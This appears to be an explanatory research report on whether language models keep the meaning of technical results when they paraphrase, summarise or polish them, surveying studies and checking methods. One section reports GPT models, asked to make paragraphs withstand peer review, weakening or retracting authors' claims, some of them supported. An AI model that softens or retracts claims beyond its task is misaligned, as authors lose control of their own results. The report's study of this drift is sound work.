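# Checking whether language models preserve meaning when they rewrite technical results

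## What does it mean for a rewrite of a technical result to keep its meaning?

A rewrite preserves the meaning of a text when it claims what the original claimed, no more and no less. Abstracts, press releases and textbooks all restate results and sometimes get them wrong, as they did before computers existed. Large language models have made restating much easier, and much technical writing now goes through one before anyone reads it. Their prose tends to be fluent whether or not a claim has changed, so someone who sees only the rewrite can't easily tell if one has.

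In this report, the source is the original technical text, and the rewriter is the language model that produces the new version, or rewrite. The checker is whatever decides whether the rewrite keeps the source's meaning, such as a similarity score, a second model, a proof-checking program, or a co-author. Meaning drift is any difference between what the source commits its author to and what the rewrite commits them to.

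Models probably rewrite technical results most often when researchers use them to polish papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used the words that models overuse to estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers carried signs of a model's writing or editing by December 2025. More than half of the Methods sections, which give the exact conditions of a study, also carried these signs. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimated the share in astronomy at 54% for 2025, and it stayed at or above 36% when they varied their assumptions. Few authors disclose that they used a model, and nearly all who do say it was for grammar, clarity or language editing.

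Even a request to correct grammar can lead a model to change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct the grammar of student essays without changing the content. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps".

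Other settings raise the same problem with higher stakes. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, ran a randomised trial of lay summaries of medical evidence. Readers understood the ChatGPT-assisted summaries as well as the human ones, but the researchers had first corrected numerical errors in the ChatGPT-assisted summaries. Hospitals use models to summarise patient records, and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". Research agents, which search for papers and cite them on their own, restate many sources at once. Mathematicians also use models to translate theorems from prose into formal languages that a proof program can read.

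### Entailment in both directions, or in one

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The usual strict definition of a paraphrase asks for this both ways. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, write it in logical notation. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the logical forms of two texts, and let $K$ be the background knowledge that all readers share. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

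$$(\phi_1 \wedge K) \models \phi_2 \quad \text{and} \quad (\phi_2 \wedge K) \models \phi_1,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\models$ means "entails".

Whether one sentence entails another depends on the background knowledge $K$. "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa" entails "the Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo" only for a reader who knows that what people paint is their work. The reverse entailment fails because a work can be something other than a painting, such as a symphony. In a technical field, $K$ includes the field's conventions, so two sentences can be equivalent for a specialist but not for other readers.

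People ordinarily use "paraphrase" much more loosely than this. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus in which only 64% of the sentence pairs that annotators accepted as paraphrases also counted as entailments in both directions. In another 28% the entailment ran in only one direction, and in 8% there was none. In one near-identical pair, the first sentence was about a higher chance of getting something and the second was about getting it. That difference rarely matters in casual speech, but in a results section it changes the reported result, and asking a model simply to "paraphrase" does not rule it out.

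Entailment in both directions is the right standard for polishing and for translation. A summary cannot meet it, because it leaves things out on purpose and so never entails the full text, but it can still follow from the source. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) calls the two one-way cases forward entailment, where the rewrite loses or generalises information, and reverse entailment, where it adds information or makes it more specific. Only forward entailment is acceptable in a summary.

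This leaves omissions unjudged. "Someone fine-tuned some models" follows from a great many machine-learning papers and summarises none of them. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, handle the matter with sets of facts. Take the facts in the source, keep those that matter for the purpose of the rewrite, and remove those that the rewrite contains. Whatever remains is an improper loss:

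$$\text{Loss} = (F_{\text{source}} \cap F_{\text{important}}) \setminus F_{\text{rewrite}}.$$

Which facts are important depends on the goal of the rewrite. A simplification for language learners can drop technical details that a layperson may need to understand the findings.

Shortening a statement can make it claim more. According to *SemantEq* (2026), which concerns formal mathematical statements, a statement that joins several claims with "and" implies what remains when one is removed, and any statement implies a version of itself with an extra hypothesis. Deleting a hypothesis therefore makes a statement stronger, so the original may not imply the shortened version. The same applies to prose. If a summary omits a whole finding, the source still implies the summary, but cutting "in mice", "may" or "about" produces a claim that the source never made. Spitale and Germani (2026) write in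 *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that a claim without its scope conditions is a different claim, not a weaker one.

### The kinds of drift, worked through an invented result

Here is an invented result of the sort that fills papers on AI safety:

"In three of five open-weight models, fine-tuning on D raised refusals on benchmark B by about 8 points (95% interval 2 to 14); closed models were not tested."

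Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, here D, and a refusal is when the model declines to answer. A hurried rewrite might change the sentence to "Fine-tuning on D reliably makes language models 8% more likely to refuse." This version is shorter and reads more smoothly, but it has at least five errors.

A reader can find where a rewrite changes the meaning by first breaking the source into commitments. A commitment is one thing that a text asserts, with its scope, strength, number, condition and degree of certainty. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, describes a simple test for each commitment, which is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. His example is a mineral inclusion holding "roughly 1.5 percent water". If the rewrite changes "roughly" to "exactly",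 a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but contradicts the rewrite. The reader can see that the claim has changed without knowing the true value. If the rewrite is supposed to be a full paraphrase, the reader also looks for a situation that the rewrite permits and the source rules out.

The table applies the test to the invented result. The last column gives a situation that fits only one of the two texts, with that text in brackets.

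| Kind of drift | Commitment in the source | Fluent rewrite that breaks it | Situation that fits only one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The result concerns five particular open-weight models | "Three in five language models refuse more on B after fine-tuning on D." | Most other models do not change (source) |
| Quantifier | Refusals rose in three of the five | "Fine-tuning on D raised refusals on B in all the open-weight models tested." | Two models stay where they were (source) |
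| Number | The rise was about 8 points | "… raised refusals on B by about 8 percent." | Refusals go from 40% to 48% (source) |
| Certainty | The interval runs from 2 to 14 | "… reliably adds 8 points to refusals on B." | The true rise is 3 points (source) |
| Causality | Fine-tuning produced the rise | "… refusals on B were about 8 points higher after fine-tuning on D." | Some other change, made at the same time, produced the rise (rewrite) |
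| Condition | The training data was D | "Fine-tuning makes three of the five open-weight models refuse more on B." | Fine-tuning on other data lowers refusals (source) |
| Negation | No one tested closed models | "… closed models showed no such rise." | No one has run a closed model (source) |
| Omission | No one tested closed models | The source without its last clause | The authors tested closed models and kept quiet about it (rewrite) |
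| Addition | Nothing about safety | "… which makes the models safer to deploy." | The extra refusals fall on harmless questions (source) |

In the number row, the digit stays the same but the amount changes. A rise of 8 points takes a refusal rate of 40% to 48%, while a rise of 8 percent takes it to about 43%. A checker that compares only the numerals will miss this. Similarly, both versions in the negation row are negative, one using "not" and the other "no", but the rewrite turns a lack of evidence for something into evidence against it.

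In the causality and omission rows, the rewrite claims less than the source. Both rewrites would pass as summaries, at least on entailment, but they fail as polishing. An editor who reports the finding of a controlled experiment as only a correlation has changed the result, even though people tend to think of drift as exaggeration.

Real rewrites combine several kinds of change. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) compare findings in papers with human-written reports of them along four dimensions: causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. In their opening example, a paper links fathers' conversations about weight with dieting among adolescents. According to the report, such talk by parents to "kids" could cause eating disorders. The report widens the scope and turns a correlation into a cause, but the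 word "could" makes it less certain than the paper. These changes might cancel out in a checker that gave each text one score for overall strength. Sensationalism fits the scheme here less well, because alarming words need not assert anything new.

A change in certainty may or may not count as a change in meaning, depending on how meaning is defined. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures certainty separately from meaning. If $c$ is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the drift is $c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$, and a positive value means that the rewrite is more confident. In the paper's example, a radiology report offers a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, and a model's paraphrase presents it as the explanation. The paper treats "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" as having the same semantic meaning but different certainty.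 By the entailment test they differ in meaning, since the first allows that X does not cause Y. The choice of term matters little as long as the checker looks for the change, but a checker told to ignore certainty and compare "content" will accept it.

The invented sentence is also ambiguous, as real sentences can be. It could mean that each of the three models rose by about 8 points, or that their average rise was about 8. If the rises were 4, 8 and 12, only the average reading is true. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis point out that one cannot in general judge entailment without choosing a reading. Rewriting the sentence as "each by about 8 points" makes that choice for the author. Strictly, this is drift even if the guess is right, and it is sensible to ask the author, rather than the checker, which reading was meant.

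### Fidelity, truth and the two errors of a checker

Whether a rewrite keeps its source's meaning doesn't depend on whether the source is correct. Suppose the invented study contains an error and the rise was really 6 points. A rewriter that changes the figure to 6 without saying so makes the text more accurate but changes its meaning. The author would want to hear about the mistake, but as a query in the margin, because a rewriter that freely corrects its source will eventually change a surprising result that was right. Strengthening a claim without new evidence also changes its meaning, even if the stronger claim turns out to be true.

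Vendeville and colleagues assume in their definitions that the source is true, and they separate faithfulness errors, which contradict the source, from factuality errors, which conflict with general knowledge but not with the source. Kaliutau likewise tells his model judges to consider only the relation between the two texts and not to check the source against outside knowledge. This makes checking easier in one way, because a co-author who cannot rerun an experiment can still see that "often" has become "always".

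A checker can approve a rewrite whose meaning has changed (a false approval) or reject one whose meaning is intact (a false rejection). Kaliutau's experiments produced both errors. He changed "often" to "always" in a passage about people mistaking familiarity for understanding, and had a model reword the rest around it. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged the change as minor and approved the passage. Another, GLM 5.3 Flash, used a detailed checklist and rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from their sources only in a heading.

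Evaluating a checker requires both its false approval rate and its false rejection rate, because a checker that rejects every rewrite never makes a false approval. A false rejection makes someone go back and compare two sentences, which is tiresome, and enough of them will teach people to ignore the checker. After a false approval, the next reader sees that the rewrite passed, has no reason to compare it with the source, and may never see a qualifier that the rewrite dropped.

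### Whether any rewording is lossless

One might object that no rewrite can fully keep the meaning of the original. Alpert (2026) writes in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay, that "every rewrite and rephrase changes the meaning". Meaning here includes emphasis and structure, which steer a reader towards some ideas and away from others. For example, a rewrite of the invented result could open with "Two of five open-weight models showed no rise in refusals after fine-tuning on D" and give every remaining fact correctly, but still leave readers with a different impression of the result.

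The philosopher Nelson Goodman took a more radical position. In *On Likeness of Meaning*, Goodman (1949) argued that no two words have exactly the same meaning. *Nelson Goodman's 'Theory of Symbols'* sets out his test, under which two terms are synonyms only if they apply to the same things and every compound built from one applies to the same things as the matching compound built from the other. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, but they fail the test because a unicorn picture is not a centaur picture. Goodman held that any two terms have some pair of matching compounds that apply to different things. *A reconception of meaning* disputes the proof but does not restore exact synonymy, because it readmits quotation as a test, and any two different expressions refer to different things when quoted.

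Goodman himself replaces sameness of meaning with likeness of meaning, a matter of degree, judged by whether two expressions can replace each other in the pertinent contexts. A check of a rewrite can likewise use a stated list of commitments that must survive, and let the two texts differ in other respects. *Enterprise Representation Simplification (ERS)* (2026) formalizes this idea for business data. Given a list $Q$ of requirements, two representations are equivalent relative to $Q$ exactly when every requirement in $Q$ survives the change, and each requirement may have its own test. If $Q$ lists the commitments of a technical result, the question of whether a rewrite means the same can be divided into answerable questions about whether each commitment survives.

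I think that is enough to save checking, but it has a price.

Someone has to write the list, and the check will miss changes to anything left off it. The right list also depends on the reader. A newsletter item about the invented result could omit the clause on closed models, but a team deciding whether to fine-tune a closed model would need it. Spitale and Germani expect the most serious problems when a summary written for the first kind of reader reaches the second without a note of its purpose. They call this a prediction because nobody has yet followed a machine-made summary from the question that prompted it to the document where it ends up.

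Alpert's objection still partly applies to lists that a model draws up from the source, because the model has to guess from the order of the words what the author meant to emphasize. An author can add "the rise is the main finding" to the list, and a checker can then reject the version that opens with the two models that did not change.

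## How often do language models change the meaning, and in which direction?

Between almost none and about three quarters of rewrites change the meaning, depending on the model, the request and what the researchers count as a change. The direction is more consistent. Most models tend to make a result broader or more certain when they summarise or paraphrase it. The main exception is recent GPT models, which often weaken an author's claims when asked to check them.

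### Summaries that broaden the conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with their sources, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Newer models have superseded all ten, so the original models' individual scores are mainly of historical interest. The coding scheme is still useful because it defines a broadened conclusion by grammatical features that different people can check independently.

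Two coders marked a text as generalised if its statement of results contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective");
- a result in the present tense (coffee does not cause extra heartbeats), where the past tense (did not) would refer only to the people in the study;
- a recommendation about what to do, such as using a particular therapy.

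A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.79 and 0.95.

LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, broadened the conclusion of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide when summarizing it. According to the source's conclusion, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but the drug had no effect on body mass index. The model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo, and it added "safe", although the source's conclusion does not mention safety.

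Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's contained one. Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20 to get the excess. Their headline figure of 26–73% is the range of this excess, in percentage points, for ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek across three prompts.

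The excess is a net figure, so a summary that broadens its source can cancel out one that narrows it. Comparing each summary with its own abstract avoids this and shows that LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 conclusions and narrowed 2, while ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3. The Claude models stayed closest to their sources. Claude 2 narrowed 13 of 200 conclusions and broadened 10.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by human experts from the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for a human one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of human summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%,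 not 97%, which is 4.85 times 20%. In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe the result as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take to mean the larger gap.

A prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90). DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one such wording, so other accuracy instructions may not have the same effect.

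It is debatable how many of these changes are errors. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a newsletter article on the study, argues that what counts as a mistake "depends on what you think summaries are for". Scientists use general language too, and 54% of the 200 original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence supported the broader claims. That does not matter for the entailment test, because a result about a trial's participants does not entail one about all patients. But the study's count gives a change of tense the same weight as a new treatment recommendation, so it is a poor guide to the harm the summaries might do.

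### Paraphrases that sound more certain

Belem and colleagues studied certainty in newer models and shorter texts. They used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Each model paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the findings as news and the X-ray sentences in simple language for patients. The researchers define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express either more or less certainty than the source:

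$$\text{CD} = \frac{\text{number of rewrites with } c(\text{rewrite}) \neq c(\text{source})}{\text{number of rewrites}}.$$

Nobody can read $c$ directly from a sentence, so Belem and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini compare the two texts without being told which was the original. It chose one of five answers, ranging from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B", and then judged the pair again with the texts in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed only in strength, the researchers kept the milder one. If the verdicts pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as a tie. Even a slight difference counts as distortion, so many of the changes may be small.

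To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the same pairs. They often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only about 0.25. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. So the judge predicts the average human answer at least as well as one more annotator would. That is enough to compare averages over hundreds of sentences, but I wouldn't put much weight on its answer for any single pair.

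The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed. The last two columns give the number of increases for every decrease.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
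| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Seven of the ten ratios clearly lean towards more certainty, and two are about even. In the remaining one, Llama made the X-ray sentences less certain more often than more certain.

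A heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, which could explain some of the lean toward greater certainty. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of hedged and confident findings. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the hedged findings but lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the confident ones.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving meaning. Within the Claude family, the share of news rewrites that were distorted fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than its smallest version. GPT-5.4 mostly erred towards caution, adding certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites and reducing it in 31%.

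The researchers also gave the models 500 whole abstracts to summarise, paraphrase or simplify. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For these longer texts the judge first had to find the matching claim in the rewrite, and no human study has validated that step.

When Belem and colleagues compared eight models of different sizes, gpt-5.4-mini had the lowest distortion on both tasks, but it was also the judge. This is a problem because a judge may overlook the kinds of changes that it or related models tend to make. A footnote in the paper reports that an older estimator based on the language model BERT puts the three GPT models in the same order, which is some evidence that the judge did not favour its own rewrites over those of the other GPT models. However, the judge could have been lenient towards all GPT models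 without changing their order, so the comparison with Claude and Gemini is less secure. The researchers had also chosen a model judge because the BERT estimators failed to detect small changes reliably in their earlier tests.

### Repeated rewriting, and attempts to prevent drift

Text often goes through a model more than once, for example when several co-authors each polish a draft. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. For scientific findings, almost all the change in certainty came in the first round. For X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating, while decreases stayed roughly flat for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

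The X-ray reports contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the findings (4.84 against 1.54), so there was more hedging to remove. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason but did not test it. Kaliutau warns that later rounds of rewriting can also hide an earlier change by rewording the rest of the passage to match it.

Users can try to prevent drift by changing the prompt or the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. The two studies found opposite effects of temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, than at 0.7, and they recommend the low setting. Belem and colleagues found 9–20% more certainty distortion at temperature 0 than at 1. Both results could be right, because the first study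 measured breadth in summaries and the second measured certainty in paraphrases, with mostly different models, but neither result supports a general rule about temperature.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt in turn: preserve the meaning, do not add unsupported content, and do not change the certainty. Together, these reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases of findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The instruction about certainty mostly changed the direction of the errors, making increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That helps if the concern is overconfidence across a whole literature, but it helps an individual author less because about four in ten rewrites still expressed the wrong degree of certainty.

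### Edits that should leave the claims alone

Correcting grammar and polishing style should not affect the claims. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their own drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They compared the revisions using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists.

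The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions, which were small and went in various directions. The models' changes all went in roughly the same direction, which the researchers link to greater support for self-driving cars. Even minimal and grammar-only edits caused what they call "concerning levels of shift".

This shows that the models rewrote far more than they should have, but it doesn't show how often they changed a claim. Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, and even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. The researchers report that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they give only examples, not a count. The setup also encouraged changes to content, because the expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording.

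*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and more reassuring result for technical papers. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were asked to polish 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. None of them added qualifications that the source did not support. In a related test of six models, polishing softened between 3% and 11% of the original claims. These figures cover only changes that weaken a claim, so they don't show whether polishing also strengthened some claims.

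### Requests to check the claims

The results change when models are asked to do more than polish. Liao and colleagues also asked the models to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review, showing them only the paragraph and a note on its place in the paper. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then recorded whether the rewrite kept each of the authors' claims. It counted a claim as softened if the rewrite weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite explicitly said that the claim did not hold or that the authors had not shown it.

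GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro softened 8% and retracted 0.2%. The effect has grown over successive GPT versions, and GPT-4o softened only 15%. It was greatest in paragraphs where authors interpret their results. GPT-6 Astra retracted at least one claim in about 40% of those paragraphs.

Models changed the meaning more when they were asked to criticise a paragraph as a reviewer would and then revise it to answer the criticism. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, a claim that a network "has better stability properties" became a statement that the authors did not claim this. Models that only polished the text three times in a row showed no such effect.

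When Liao and colleagues asked simply for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra retracted claims as often as when the request mentioned peer review. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader, so the same kind of instruction can change the meaning in opposite directions depending on the model and the task.

Many of the retractions were good scientific advice. Two PhD students compared 58 of the claims, and GPT-6 Astra's rewrites of them, with the full papers. The rewrites came from a prompt about reviewers' likely concerns. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims. Both thought 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. In one of the unnecessary changes, GPT-6 Astra retracted a claim that the paper's own readability scores supported.

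All 48 changes, even the warranted ones, are meaning drift. Readers also notice the difference. Four PhD students rated from 1 to 5 how certain the authors seemed, and the average fell from 4.35 for GPT-6 Astra's polished versions to 3.38 for the versions that addressed reviewers' concerns.

### How often people do the same

People also exaggerate research when they retell it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described. Among the releases where each kind of exaggeration was possible, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made stronger causal claims from correlational data, and 36% made stronger inferences about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

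When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% of stories when the release did not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the release, though that is the natural explanation. The releases were from 2011, and practice may have improved. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in the title of a later paper that causal overstatements in press releases have since fallen.

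These figures don't support ranking models against press officers, because the studies measured different things. Two other comparisons are closer. Expert summaries in NEJM Journal Watch were much less general than the models' summaries of the same articles. Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on human-written news about the same scientific findings, and it found a change in certainty in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44–75% for the models. The news comparison is only rough, because the journalists had more context and their own editorial aims, but both comparisons suggest that models change the meaning more than competent people doing similar work.

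Clinicians who edit AI-drafted medical notes also tend to make them more cautious. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at 62,811 passages that clinicians had replaced. Hedges appeared in 5,088 of the AI's passages and in 6,756 of the clinicians' replacements. The drafts may have been overconfident, or the clinicians may have known of doubts that the AI could not have picked up.

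Published abstracts show a similar pattern. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. Models could produce this pattern by deleting hedges without adding stronger verbs. But the field also changed in other ways over those years, and the comparison cannot separate those effects from the effect of the models.

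### Why rewriters drift

Researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them. Random word choice is the easiest to dismiss, because Belem and colleagues found more distortion when they removed the randomness. They also tested whether models strengthen the claims they express support for. They prompted each model to state how far it supported each finding, then compared the answers with the changes in its rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, so a model's stated support for a claim does not seem to explain how it changes the claim.

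Shortening is a plausible cause of the gain in certainty. English sentences usually remain grammatical without their hedges, so hedges are easy to cut when a model is shortening a text. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that compress their stored memories. For paraphrases, Belem and colleagues controlled for length and also compared rewrites of matched length, and found that differences in length did not fully explain the gain.

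Models may also imitate the conventions of science journalism. When asked for news, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". The smallest GPT model mostly kept phrases like "We find" and changed the certainty less often. Imitation may explain part of the difference between news and paraphrases. But the human-written news showed far less distortion than the models' versions, and models also change the certainty of claims in plain paraphrases, which don't call for a journalistic style.

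Training on human preferences is a plausible explanation, according to both Belem and colleagues and Peters and Chin-Yee. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people may rate confident answers more highly. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research on question answering in which models became more likely to use confident wording after such training. Neither team compared rewrites by the same model before and after this training, so for rewriting this remains a hypothesis. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but one model is weak evidence.

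Another possibility is that models interpret general statements, or generics, more broadly than people do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek took generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to apply more widely than laypeople did, and that laypeople took them to apply more widely than most scientists did. A model that reads a source's generics too broadly could well restate them too broadly. This would not explain why models replace specific results with generics, which was the most common kind of broadening in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

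Of the factors that may affect whether a model changes the meaning, the wording of the request has the best experimental support, because researchers have varied it while keeping the source and the model the same. Asking for news instead of a paraphrase raised certainty distortion in all five models that Belem and colleagues tested. Asking GPT-6 Astra to check claims rather than polish them made it retract some.

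Liao and colleagues could not tell which part of training makes GPT models react so strongly to a request to check claims, but they found that AI reviewers reward the resulting style. Two models from other developers gave higher scores to the rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns than to the polished ones. Deleting only the qualifications that the source did not support lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Training a writing model with such reviewers could therefore teach it to add unsupported qualifications.

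## Which changes do automatic measures catch?

People or large language models compared two texts closely to find most of the changes described so far. Anyone with thousands of rewrites to check will want a cheaper method. Automatic measures take the source and the rewrite and return a score or a list of differences. Adding a rule for rejecting rewrites, such as a minimum score, turns a measure into a checker.

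Suppose a model polishes the invented result about refusals into this:

"In open-weight models, fine-tuning on D raised refusals on benchmark B by 8 points (95% interval 2 to 14); closed models were not tested."

The rewrite drops "three of five" and changes "about 8" to "8", so a checker should reject it. The predictions below about this sentence come from reasoning about how each measure works, not from running the measures.

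### Shared words and similar embeddings

The oldest measures count the words that two texts share. One of them, ROUGE, reports recall ($R$), the share of the original's words that appear in the new text, and precision ($P$), the share of the new text's words that come from the original. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. If "open-weight" and "95%" count as one word each, the source has 28 words and the polished version has 24, all of them from the source, so precision is 1, recall is 0.86 and F1 is 0.92.

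A faithful rewording might read, "Further training on D made three of five open-weight models refuse about 8 points more often on benchmark B (95% interval 2 to 14); nobody tested closed models." It shares only 21 of its 28 words with the source, so its F1 is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to accept this rewording will also accept the version that omitted "three of five".

The same thing happens with real text. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), which covers policy briefs based on scientific papers, ROUGE fell sharply after changes to grammar and phrasing alone. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that word-overlap scores generally correlated poorly with human judgments of accuracy, even when each sentence had four human-written versions to compare against.

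Embeddings are supposed to get past the wording. If the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the embeddings of the two texts, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A checker accepts the rewrite if the cosine is above a set threshold. It would almost certainly accept the polished sentence, which shares the source's topic and nearly all of its words.

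A one-word change can reverse a sentence's claim while barely changing its embedding. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" had similarity scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 with three embedding models. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences even raised it to 0.98. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), this happens because embedding models learn to represent words by the contexts in which they occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. Further training on examples of negation and hedging improved one model's results on negation tests.

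Technical text also depends on quantities, which embeddings represent poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look alike. Across all 24 models, the similarities ordered pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models were not clearly better.

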